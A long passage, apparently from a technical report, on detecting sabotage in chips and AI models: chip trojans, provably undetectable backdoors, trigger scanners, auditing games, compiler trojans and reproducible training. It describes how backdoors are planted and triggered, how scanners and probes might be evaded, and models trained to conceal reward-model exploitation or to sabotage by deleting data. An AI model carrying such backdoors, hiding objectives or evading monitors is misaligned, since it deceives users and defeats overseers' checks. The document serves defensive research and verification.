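The dispute has since become part of a wider trade conflict. In January 2026 China restricted imports of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, to special circumstances such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that experts disagreed about whether Beijing was motivated by security, support for its own chipmakers or bargaining with Washington. Nvidia was selling only small numbers of the H200 in China later that year, partly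 because Beijing was slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Because Beijing may have had motives other than security, its reluctance to buy is poor evidence that it found a backdoor.

### No confirmed case at a foundry

| Who acted, or allegedly acted | Case | What changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | No publicly confirmed case | – | – |
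| Designer | ProASIC3 | Undocumented access key | Good for the key, none for malice |
| Designer | Volkswagen | Software that recognised emissions tests | Conclusive |
| Designer | Nvidia H20 | Alleged tracking and remote shutdown | No public technical evidence |
| Secret owner | Crypto AG | Weakened encryption | Very strong |
| Interceptor | NSA | Implants in network equipment | Strong |
| Board factory | Supermicro | Alleged extra chip on the board | Weak and disputed |
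| Unknown | Syrian radar | Alleged off switch | Rumour |
| Dealers | Counterfeit parts | Fake or substandard chips | Conclusive, but for fraud |

No foundry is publicly confirmed to have added a trojan to a customer's chip. Perera (2012), in *Purposefully Manufactured Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Technology Microchips*, found no confirmed unclassified report of a compromised microchip of any kind, although the ProASIC3 arguably qualifies. The Defense Science Board came closest to claiming otherwise in 2017, when it said it had seen incidents that "may have been unsuccessful attacks on critical weapons systems" through malicious insertion, but it gave no details and did not say where in the supply chain they occurred.

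This record fits the 2023 Air Force panel's view that fabrication is one of the safer stages. But the record would look the same if foundry trojans were the hardest kind to find.

### Two readings of a thin record

One reading is that foundries don't sabotage chips because they would ruin themselves. A commentary on the A2 trojan in Communications of the ACM argues that no foundry wants customers to identify it as untrustworthy. A modern factory costs about $15 billion and has to run at full capacity to pay for itself, so losing its customers' trust would be disastrous. Suppose sabotage is worth G to the foundry, exposure would cost it L, and the probability of exposure is d. Sabotage then makes business sense only if

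G > d × L

If L is $15 billion and d is 10%, the expected loss is $1.5 billion, far more than most buyers of sabotage would pay. If d is 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $15 million, which an intelligence agency could easily afford. Deterrence therefore works only if customers have a reasonable chance of discovering the trojan, so anyone who believes foundry trojans are practically undetectable cannot also rely on the foundry's fear of discovery. According to the commentary, there is no good technical defence against A2, and a third party trusted by both the foundry and its customers should monitor the factory.

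The argument also depends on companies wanting to make money. A single employee might not care what happens to the foundry, and a government might force the foundry's managers to cooperate. Crypto AG's owners cared more about intelligence than profit. Its history suggests that suspicion alone may not drive customers away. Iran arrested one of its salesmen in 1992, and the Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the company's machines, yet Crypto AG kept selling them until 2018.

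Foundry trojans could also be rare because attackers have easier options. The Defense Science Board points out that complex chips inevitably contain accidental flaws, and that an attacker who finds one can avoid the expense and risk of planting a trojan. In 2015, for example, researchers showed that programs could gain full privileges by exploiting a flaw called Rowhammer in common memory chips. Manufacturers had been selling chips with this flaw since 2010, and the board says essentially every computer made in that period was vulnerable. If this is why sabotage is rare, better security could make it more common by leaving attackers fewer accidental flaws to use.

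Alternatively, sabotage may happen without anyone noticing. The board warns that a well-made trojan can't be detected until somebody activates it, and may then look like a design flaw. It also found in 2017 that the Defense Department had no system whose main purpose was to collect reports of attacks on electronic components, so reports of even a suspicious failure might never have reached anyone looking for a pattern.

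How much the lack of confirmed cases proves depends on how likely each one was to become public. If foundries have sabotaged k designs and each had an independent probability d of exposure, the probability that none has come to light is

(1 − d)^k

If 50 designs were sabotaged and each had a 20% chance of being exposed, the chance that none would be exposed is about one in 70,000, so the clean record would be excellent evidence that no such campaign exists. If each had a 1% chance, the chance that none would be exposed is about 61%, and the record would be very weak evidence. Nobody has published a good estimate of the actual chance of exposure. The confirmed cases suggest that it may be low, since leaked documents and insiders, rather than customers' inspections, exposed Crypto AG and the NSA's interceptions.

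Researchers could estimate part of d by having a trusted team slip altered chips into ordinary deliveries and counting how many the buyer's staff notice. A survey of real chips would measure sabotage more directly. Companies that hold their own layouts could submit randomly chosen designs from many foundries for the kind of imaging that Puschner and colleagues used. If inspectors examine n designs, can detect a share s of trojans and find none, they can say with about 95% confidence that the share of sabotaged designs is below

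3 / (s × n)

With 300 designs and a detection rate of 90%, the limit would be about 1.1%. The detection rate would be lower if a foundry altered only some chips of a design or made its changes in the doping. Inspectors could also take apart chips that failed in weapons for no known reason, since foundry trojans, if they exist, should be more common among those chips than in a random sample. A single confirmed trojan would prove that deterrence sometimes fails. Finding hundreds of clean designs would strengthen the case that sabotage is rare, but it wouldn't show whether fear or convenience is the reason.

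Off-the-shelf chips would be the hardest to include in a survey, because only the maker has the layout to compare them against. If makers let independent inspectors use their layouts, the inspectors could find chips that foundries had altered. They would still miss a trojan that the maker had designed in, because the chip would match its layout.

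## Can a finished model be checked without a clean reference?

An inspector who has a chip's layout can tell whether the foundry changed the design, but an AI model has no equivalent layout. A user who trusts the base model that a supplier started from can subtract its weights from the finished model's and examine the difference. Other users have to judge the finished model without a reference.

### Easier to read, harder to interpret

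A program can load every weight exactly, while the most careful public test of chip imaging found 37 of 40 planted changes. Sampling is no problem either. A chip buyer may have to destroy hundreds of chips to find the few that a foundry altered, but every copy of a released model is the same file, as a hash confirms, so one inspection covers them all. (This applies only to downloaded models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it at any time.)

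A model is also easy to test. The tester can repeat a prompt under identical settings, change one word at a time and record every intermediate value in the calculation. The tester can also set some weights to zero or train the model further and see how its behaviour changes, whereas nobody can rewire a finished chip to find out what a suspicious gate does.

But the tester still doesn't know what a bad weight looks like. Without a specification, a weight of 0.013 is neither right nor wrong. A backdoor is also rarely in one place. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control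 the output. Others carried the signal through the model or tracked the new language. Switching off some of the features that carried the signal suppressed the backdoor. But the researchers knew the trigger from the start and could compare prompts with and without it, which a buyer can't do.

A clean base model makes the search much easier. Khilar looked for triggers in the weights alone, without running the suspect model, and fixed the scoring rule before creating the test backdoors. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two small models, the rule's top candidate from the entire vocabulary was part of the trigger. For the four-token trigger described earlier, a random pick would be right about once in 12,000. The rule failed on eight models whose training had penalised the telltale pattern. The trigger still ranked first somewhere in each, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, and Khilar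 has not found a way to correct for this.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

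Write h for the classifier that honest training would produce and h̃ for the one with the backdoor. Each outputs 1 for "approve" or −1 for "refuse". The key turns any application x into a very similar application x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The definition has a black-box version, in which the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers, and a stronger white-box version, in which the tester also has the weights and knows how the layers connect.

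The black-box construction runs a small digital signature check alongside the classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as the signature on it. Almost every input fails and receives the normal answer. Only the holder of the secret key can make an input that passes, so a tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. Reading the weights doesn't help the tester forge one, but it may reveal the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

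To defeat white-box testers, they turned to a simpler kind of model called random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in gᵢ and x. An honest trainer picks the vectors gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks vectors that look random but are chosen so that, for a secret vector k, every ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the decision.

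Anyone without the key would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is hard in order to find the regularity. The trainer can use the bank's own data and follow the prescribed procedure exactly, tampering only with the random numbers.

| Model | Who cannot detect the backdoor | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | A tester who sees only inputs and answers | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
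| Random Fourier features | A tester with the weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| One hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron | A tester with the weights and training data | Finding a faint hidden pattern in random data is hard |

With the random Fourier backdoor, anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, then use it on any application. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness, because seeing signed examples doesn't enable anyone to sign a new one.

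### What the theorem says about language models

Theorems by Goldwasser and colleagues support the claim that a skilled attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is broader than the theorems justify, and cruder backdoors may still be easy to detect.

The white-box proofs also cover much simpler networks than today's language models. These networks have a single hidden layer whose weights stay at their random initial values, whereas a language model has dozens of layers, all adjusted by training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept for this reason, and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive training.

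The signature backdoor works in a network of any size and can survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, using one extra layer, so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the signature check stays hidden from them. A model that training can't change would also look suspicious.

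*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) considers publishers who obfuscate a model before release, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand its inner workings. If a very strong form of obfuscation exists, a publisher can add a backdoor to any such network without a white-box tester noticing. The paper extends this result to language models by assuming a method for hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Their proof compares obfuscated models with and without a backdoor, so a cautious buyer could refuse obfuscated models.

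A newer result limits what attackers can do with the most common technique, mislabelled training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that a model can respond to a trigger only if training taught it to recognise one. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule, since a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also have been too hard for the model.

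Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and it was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule depended on all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret factor, the attacked models and the defenders' reconstructions were both about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

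This is reassuring after an incident, when investigators have examples of the trigger, but a buyer who has never seen one can't use the method. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a known backdoor from finding out whether a model has one. A dishonest publisher can also write the weights directly instead of relying on labels. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues did this in 2024 by building cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They claimed that nobody without the secret can set off the backdoor, even with access to the weights, which is a weaker claim than a proof that nobody can detect it.

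The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a good enough scanner will find every backdoor in every kind of model, but it doesn't prove that backdoors in large language models are undetectable.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, reply that the user may not need to find the backdoor. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

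Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks P for x + u and for y − u. The user then asks P to add the two results, and u cancels out:

(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y

All three answers are right about 0.85³, or 61%, of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result. With 101 repetitions, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time if the errors are independent. An attacker who corrupts P's answer for one pair of x and y gains very little, because P almost never receives that pair.

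The 2024 paper proves that similar methods work for models when the correct answers closely follow a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. These conditions depend only on the task, so a dishonest publisher can't violate them. They also exclude most of what people ask language models to do. For example, nobody knows how to break a request for a computer program into random requests whose answers combine into the program.

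Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested defending against backdoors by adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to require a larger change, and adding enough noise to block that change may ruin the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

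A defender could also leave the backdoor in place and try to recognise the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game. The attacker chooses a function f, then receives a randomly chosen input x\* and produces a function f\* that gives a different answer on x\* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and must decide which pair it received.

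The defender's method is to learn from random examples what the answer should be, then compare this with the answer the function actually gives. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, the examples will almost certainly be clean. As with the FANCI tool for chip designs, a rare trigger helps the defender. With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of failure is on the order of

d × ε

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different functions the attacker could have chosen from. For d = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, that is on the order of one in a thousand.

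Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues show that they can still win the game if the functions are easy to learn from examples. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, however, they can't win it for the much larger class of all circuits of reasonable size. The game also requires the attacker to accept a randomly chosen trigger. This requirement fits an intruder who tampers with a clean model better than it fits a publisher, who can design the model around a trigger of its choice.

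Run-time detection has worked well in some experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which a simple probe of a model's internal activity detected when a backdoor was about to act. Given a random triggered prompt and a random normal one, the probe scored the triggered prompt higher more than 99% of the time. It worked even when researchers had built it from general examples that did not contain the trigger. A model's user can add such a probe after delivery, whereas a chip's monitor has to go in before fabrication. However, researchers had planted the backdoors under controlled conditions, and a publisher who expects a probe might train the model to defeat it.

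### Six years of TrojAI

The largest public effort to detect backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the intelligence research agency that also funded split manufacturing. TrojAI started in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to more kinds of AI and to removing backdoors. Reese and colleagues published the program's final report in January 2026.

The program gave teams reference sets of models with and without trojans, which they could use to develop their detectors, and evaluated the detectors on other models that it kept secret. Like the sample chips in power fingerprinting, the clean reference models showed how much untampered examples normally differ from one another, but they were not clean copies of the suspect models.

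The program produced two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and takes little compute, and Reese and colleagues found that it worked best on small models with an available reference set. In large, complex models, the traces of a trojan became too faint to measure, which is also a problem for power fingerprinting on large chips.

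Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to the trigger. With an image classifier, the tester can search for a small patch that pushes every picture into the same category, repeating the search for each category the attacker might have targeted. This takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions, especially as the models grew. It transfers poorly to language models, because they have no short list of possible outputs to try and an enormous number of possible inputs. The trigger may also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase.

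Finding a patch that fools the model can still mislead the tester, because the weakness may be an attacker's work or an accident of training. A buyer might want to reject the model in either case, but accusing the publisher would require more evidence.

Reese and colleagues give no overall detection rate in their summary. They report that a detector that worked for images often failed for text, and that adapting it took substantial work. The teams could reduce a trojan's effect, but they could not be certain they had removed it completely without damaging the model. Reese and colleagues also say that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models and would need an infeasible amount of computing. This judgement rests on less experience than the program's findings on image classifiers, because work on large language models could begin only after Meta released the weights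 of LLaMA in February 2023.

### Scanners for language models

Less than two weeks after the date on that report, Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight language models that works without a clean reference or any knowledge of the backdoor. The scanner is based on three observations about models with backdoors, described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

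The most useful property of backdoored language models for this check is that they tend to output the training examples that planted the backdoor, because language models memorise parts of their training data. When researchers prompted a model with only the special markers that normally structure a chat, it often output fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. This narrows the search for the trigger from all possible phrases to those in the model's output.

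The trigger also leaves traces inside the model. When a model produces a word, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier word influences it. Microsoft found that the words of a trigger attract attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The output becomes much more predictable too, which researchers measure by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. If ten continuations are equally likely, H is about 3.3 bits. If the trigger makes one continuation certain, H falls to zero.

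Finally, an inexact version of a trigger can also activate a backdoor. In one test model, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, but a fragment of it could also work. The scanner therefore doesn't need to find the exact phrase. It collects the text that the model reproduces, picks out suspicious pieces, scores them for all three signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

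Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, each in its clean form and with planted backdoors. The clean versions were used to measure false alarms, not as references for the scanner. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner also recovered a working trigger in most of the six models trained to produce insecure code, a more variable payload.

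That is a strong result for a method without a reference, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, a test on 13 clean models would have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. The exact rate matters to anyone who scans a whole library of models. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor and the false-alarm rate were 5%, the scanner would flag about 57 clean models for each backdoor it found.

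Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends it as one defence among several. Results from other studies differ on how closely a phrase must match the trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoor, and their position in the prompt hardly mattered. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a search on another model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top, but none of them activated the backdoor. Both results can hold if a model responds to pieces of the trigger's text but not to phrases with a similar meaning. Attackers may also be able to train a model to ignore inexact triggers. A scanner that depends on them could then fail, as FANCI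 did against trojans designed to evade it.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* includes a smaller test of a different scanner, again without clean references. The scanner gave each of eight models one of three verdicts. It correctly labelled the three models with backdoors as backdoored, but labelled all five clean models "suspicious". For a buyer, this is worse than the 517 false alarms in the chip-imaging test, because a person could check those by eye, but the buyer has no obvious way to clear a suspicious model.

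### Blind audits

Some researchers have tested human investigators instead of programs. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The objective involved reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned to exploit their systematic biases and conceal that it did so, according to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

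Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the first three teams all found the objective and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. The article doesn't list a clean version of the model among what the teams received.

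The successful teams had training data as well as the weights, so the exercise doesn't show whether the weights alone would have been enough. Users of open-weight models usually have no training data, which gives them less access than the successful teams but more than the team that failed. Four teams is also a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance of it being the team with the least access.

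The model was in some ways easier to catch than one with a backdoor, because a general tendency to write what reward models score highly can appear in many conversations, while a backdoor with a rare trigger may not appear in any. The teams also investigated only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so the exercise could not measure how often good auditors would wrongly flag a clean model.

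To make such exercises repeatable, Sheshadri and colleagues later released a replica of the model and its datasets so that other researchers could try their methods on the same target. This makes results comparable, but the answer is now public, so developers may tune their tools to it, as chip researchers could with the Trust-Hub collection.

Anthropic then trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data or breaking code with unwanted changes. The models did this when Anthropic's staff used them but generally not elsewhere, so the setting acted as a kind of trigger. Anthropic did not train them to hide the sabotage or evade the audit, so catching them is a minimum standard. An audit that meets it could still miss a backdoor whose maker had tried to conceal it. Anthropic also has the original model from which it made these versions, an advantage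 that an outside user of a suspect model wouldn't have.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that human auditing exercises are hard to scale up because auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, their skill varies, and there are too few experts for statistically meaningful results. It proposes using AI systems as auditors instead. Such a system can examine the same model a hundred times without remembering the answer, so researchers can calculate its success rate. That rate would apply only to the kinds of hidden behaviour that researchers had thought to plant, and an audit that finds nothing can't rule out other kinds. DARPA's tests of altered chips had the same problem.

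### Backdoors outside the weights

All these methods assume that the backdoor is in the weights. A model also needs code that determines how its layers connect and use the weights, and Microsoft points out that attackers can tamper with either the code or the weights. An attacker could add a small branch to the code that looks for a pattern in the input and overrides the answer when it finds one. The weights could still be identical to those of a clean model, so even a user with a perfect reference would find no difference between them. Reese and colleagues list architecture backdoors separately from manipulated weights.

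For common types of model, the user can avoid this problem by ignoring the publisher's code and loading the weights into a trusted version. A publisher with an unusual architecture can deny users that option, and they would then have to read the code closely, though it is short compared with the weights. The publisher may also be able to move the extra branch into the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that a network with only four layers can perform some kinds of signature check, so a large model would have plenty of room for one.

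A backdoor can also be split between a model and the chip that runs it. In *HAMLOCK* (2025), the attacker very slightly changes a few of the model's neurons and adds two small circuits to the chip. One circuit checks values during the calculation against a set pattern, and when they match, the other adds a number that shifts the result. A tester who examines the weights sees only a few slightly unusual neurons, and one who runs the model on a clean chip won't see the backdoor work, because the circuits are missing. *HAMLOCK* reports that the circuits affect the chip's power use and other emissions by far less than the normal variation, so they would be hard to detect by measuring the chip. It also reports that the attack evades the best existing defences without any special adjustment. However, the attacker needs influence over both the model and the chip, which few attackers have.

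The division leaves the user a way to detect the backdoor, because when the chip adds its bias, it no longer calculates what the published weights specify. A trusted slower chip that checks the whole calculation, as in *Verifiable ASICs*, would reject the result without anyone finding the trigger or the extra circuits. Users who can't afford that could run the same prompts on another company's chips and compare the answers, but this exposes the backdoor only if one of the prompts happens to activate it.

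## Can a training run be checked by someone who did not do it?

Finished models are hard to inspect because nobody knows what the weights should be. Someone could find out by repeating the training. Getting exactly the same weights would be strong evidence that the publisher used the data and procedure it declared. Programmers found a solution to a similar problem with compilers long before anyone trained a large language model.

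### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's remedy

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, the file that the computer runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a tampered compiler can produce a binary that does something the source code doesn't describe, even when a careful buyer has read the source and compiled it themselves.

Ken Thompson, who co-created Unix, put two trojans into a C compiler. The first recognised the source code of the Unix login program and made the compiled program also accept a password Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he added a second trojan that recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both trojans into the new binary. He could then compile this version once, install the binary and delete both trojans from the source. After that, anyone who compiled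 the clean compiler source with the tampered binary got another tampered binary, with "no trace in source anywhere."

Accounts differ on whether anyone detected Thompson's compiler trojan. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. But thaliaarchi, in *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes that cites online discussions, reports that a bug in the trojan made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and that a colleague noticed. If that account is right, the colleague found the trojan because a compiler shouldn't change when it repeatedly recompiles the same source.

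Wheeler's remedy uses a second compiler from a different developer. Call the suspect binary A, its source code S and the second compiler T. The check has four steps:

1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the build is not repeatable, and the checker has to fix that first. A match doesn't clear A, because Thompson's compiler also reproduces itself.
2. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B. Its bytes will differ from A's, since T translates code in its own way, but B should behave as S prescribes.
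3. Compile S with B to get C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If S is the true source of A, then A and B behave identically and must translate the same source into the same binary, so A equals C. If A and C differ, either A contains something that isn't in S or one of the test's conditions has failed. A trojan in A can't influence C, because nobody runs A in steps 2 and 3.

T can contain trojans, as long as none of them reacts to S in the same way as A's does. An attacker could arrange such a match only by tampering with both compilers. Wheeler suggests using a T that is older than A or runs on a different type of computer, which makes such tampering less likely. He demonstrated the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with the widely used gcc as T.

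The checker needs the source code and a repeatable build. Even untampered builds can differ if the compiler writes the current time into its output or uses memory it never initialized. The method shows only that the source and the binary correspond, a limit that matters a great deal for AI models. If somebody wrote a trojan into S itself, A and C would both contain it and the comparison would succeed, so somebody still has to read the source.

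### What a model's source would include

| | Compiler | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | Binary | Weights |
| Main ingredients | Source code | Training data and training code |
| Choices that affect the result | Compiler options, time stamps | Order of the data, random starting weights, learning rate and other settings |
| Tool that makes the product | Another compiler | GPUs (the chips that do the training) and their software |
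| Effort of a rebuild | Minutes or hours on one computer | Days to months on many GPUs |

A checker needs everything in the middle three rows. The order of the data matters because each batch of text shifts the weights slightly, and the next batch starts from the shifted weights. The starting weights are random, so the checker also needs the seed, the number from which the computer generates them.

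One part of Wheeler's method does not carry over to training. T translates code differently from A, but this difference disappears in step 3 because B only has to behave correctly for C to come out right. Training has no step that removes such differences, so if independent hardware gives slightly different numbers, the differences go straight into the weights. Someone checking a model therefore wants different equipment for Wheeler's reason, but needs identical equipment to get an exact match.

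*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes that the trainer store the data, its order and the settings, combine their hashes into one hash and sign it. A checker could later repeat all or part of the training from these records. The proposal assumes that the records fully determine the result of training, but the same records usually produce a different result on a different type of GPU.

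### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, adding 0.004 gives 1.004, which it rounds back to 1.00. Adding the second 0.004 gives the same result, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

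GPUs keep more digits but perform huge numbers of additions, divided among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU divide the work differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), repeated training runs on the same type of GPU produced identical models, but runs on different types did not, even with the same software, seed and data order. The tiny differences grew during training. Such models may be equally accurate overall and still disagree on many individual inputs, and their hashes do not match.

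Different GPUs can get slightly different results from the same calculation. Srivastava and colleagues therefore train with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's results to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences because they are in the last digits. Rounding can fail when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two permitted values. For example, if results are rounded to whole numbers, 2.4999 on one GPU becomes 2, while 2.5001 on another becomes 3. To prevent such mismatches, the trainer logs which way it rounded in these close cases, and the auditor copies those choices when repeating the training.

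In tests, this method produced exactly the same weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, both when training an image model with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per training step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for storing the weights at every step. The auditor used almost none of the log, correcting only about 20 to 25 roundings per step.

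Both sides also save a hash of the weights at regular intervals. If the final hashes differ, they find the first mismatch by comparing the hashes at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of the half where the mismatch began, and repeating. With 1,000 saved hashes, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge can then rerun only the training between the last matching hash and the first mismatch. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash loses the dispute.

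A dishonest trainer could falsify the rounding log, but it could only choose among models that an honest run might have produced with slightly different rounding. That isn't enough to plant a backdoor of its choice. Srivastava and colleagues still want more research on what a trainer could achieve this way.

The more serious limits are practical. The auditor has to repeat all the training. Large models normally train with numbers of 16 bits or fewer because higher precision is slow. They also train on many GPUs at once, a case Srivastava and colleagues left for future work. Nobody has shown that exact repetition is practical for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

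### What a fully open model permits

Most publishers of open-weight models don't release their training data, so users cannot try to rebuild the models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Ai2's models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Ai2 released every stage of their training, including the data, the code and the checkpoints (intermediate versions of the weights). The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* puts the main dataset at six trillion tokens.

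On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five smaller models with the same degree of openness and 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* also gives training times. The smallest model, with 275 million weights, takes about a day on eight GPUs, or some 190 GPU-hours. The largest, with 2.7 billion weights, takes about a week on 128 GPUs, or some 21,500 GPU-hours. If a GPU costs $5 an hour to rent, rebuilding the smallest model would cost about $1,000 and rebuilding the largest about $110,000.

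The computing required is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so training a model with 32 billion weights on six trillion tokens would take 13 or 14 times as much computing as the largest Olmicro model did. On the same hardware, that would cost about $1.5 million. Most users couldn't pay that, but a government or a large company could, and a single rebuild would serve everyone who had downloaded the model. Wheeler proposed a similar arrangement for compilers, in which a few trusted organisations would do the check and publish the hashes of the binaries that passed. The developer could show these organisations the source code without releasing it to the public.

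Open data is useful even if nobody rebuilds the model. Suppose Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" model came with its training data, and a user noticed that it answered strangely after that phrase. The user could search the data for the phrase, find the planted examples and see what behaviour they trained into the model. With the checkpoints, the user could also see when the behaviour first appeared. Ai2 reports that independent researchers have used its open releases to uncover unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge. These were unintentional flaws, but an investigator would use the same methods for a backdoor.

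All of this helps mainly after somebody has noticed a symptom. Olmicro is also tiny by commercial standards, and companies that compete on data quality have good reason not to follow Ai2's example.

### Training transcripts

Checkpoints let a verifier check part of a training run without repeating all of it. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a scheme for proving that a developer did the work of training a model. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains, the developer hands over a series of checkpoints, a record of which data it used between them, and other information, such as the state of the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights. The verifier picks a segment, repeats the training from its first checkpoint and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

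Because honest reruns differ slightly, the verifier has to allow some error. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure it as

error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

where W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W₁ is the reported checkpoint at the end, Ŵ is the verifier's own result, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 1 unit apart, the error is 0.1. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen limit.

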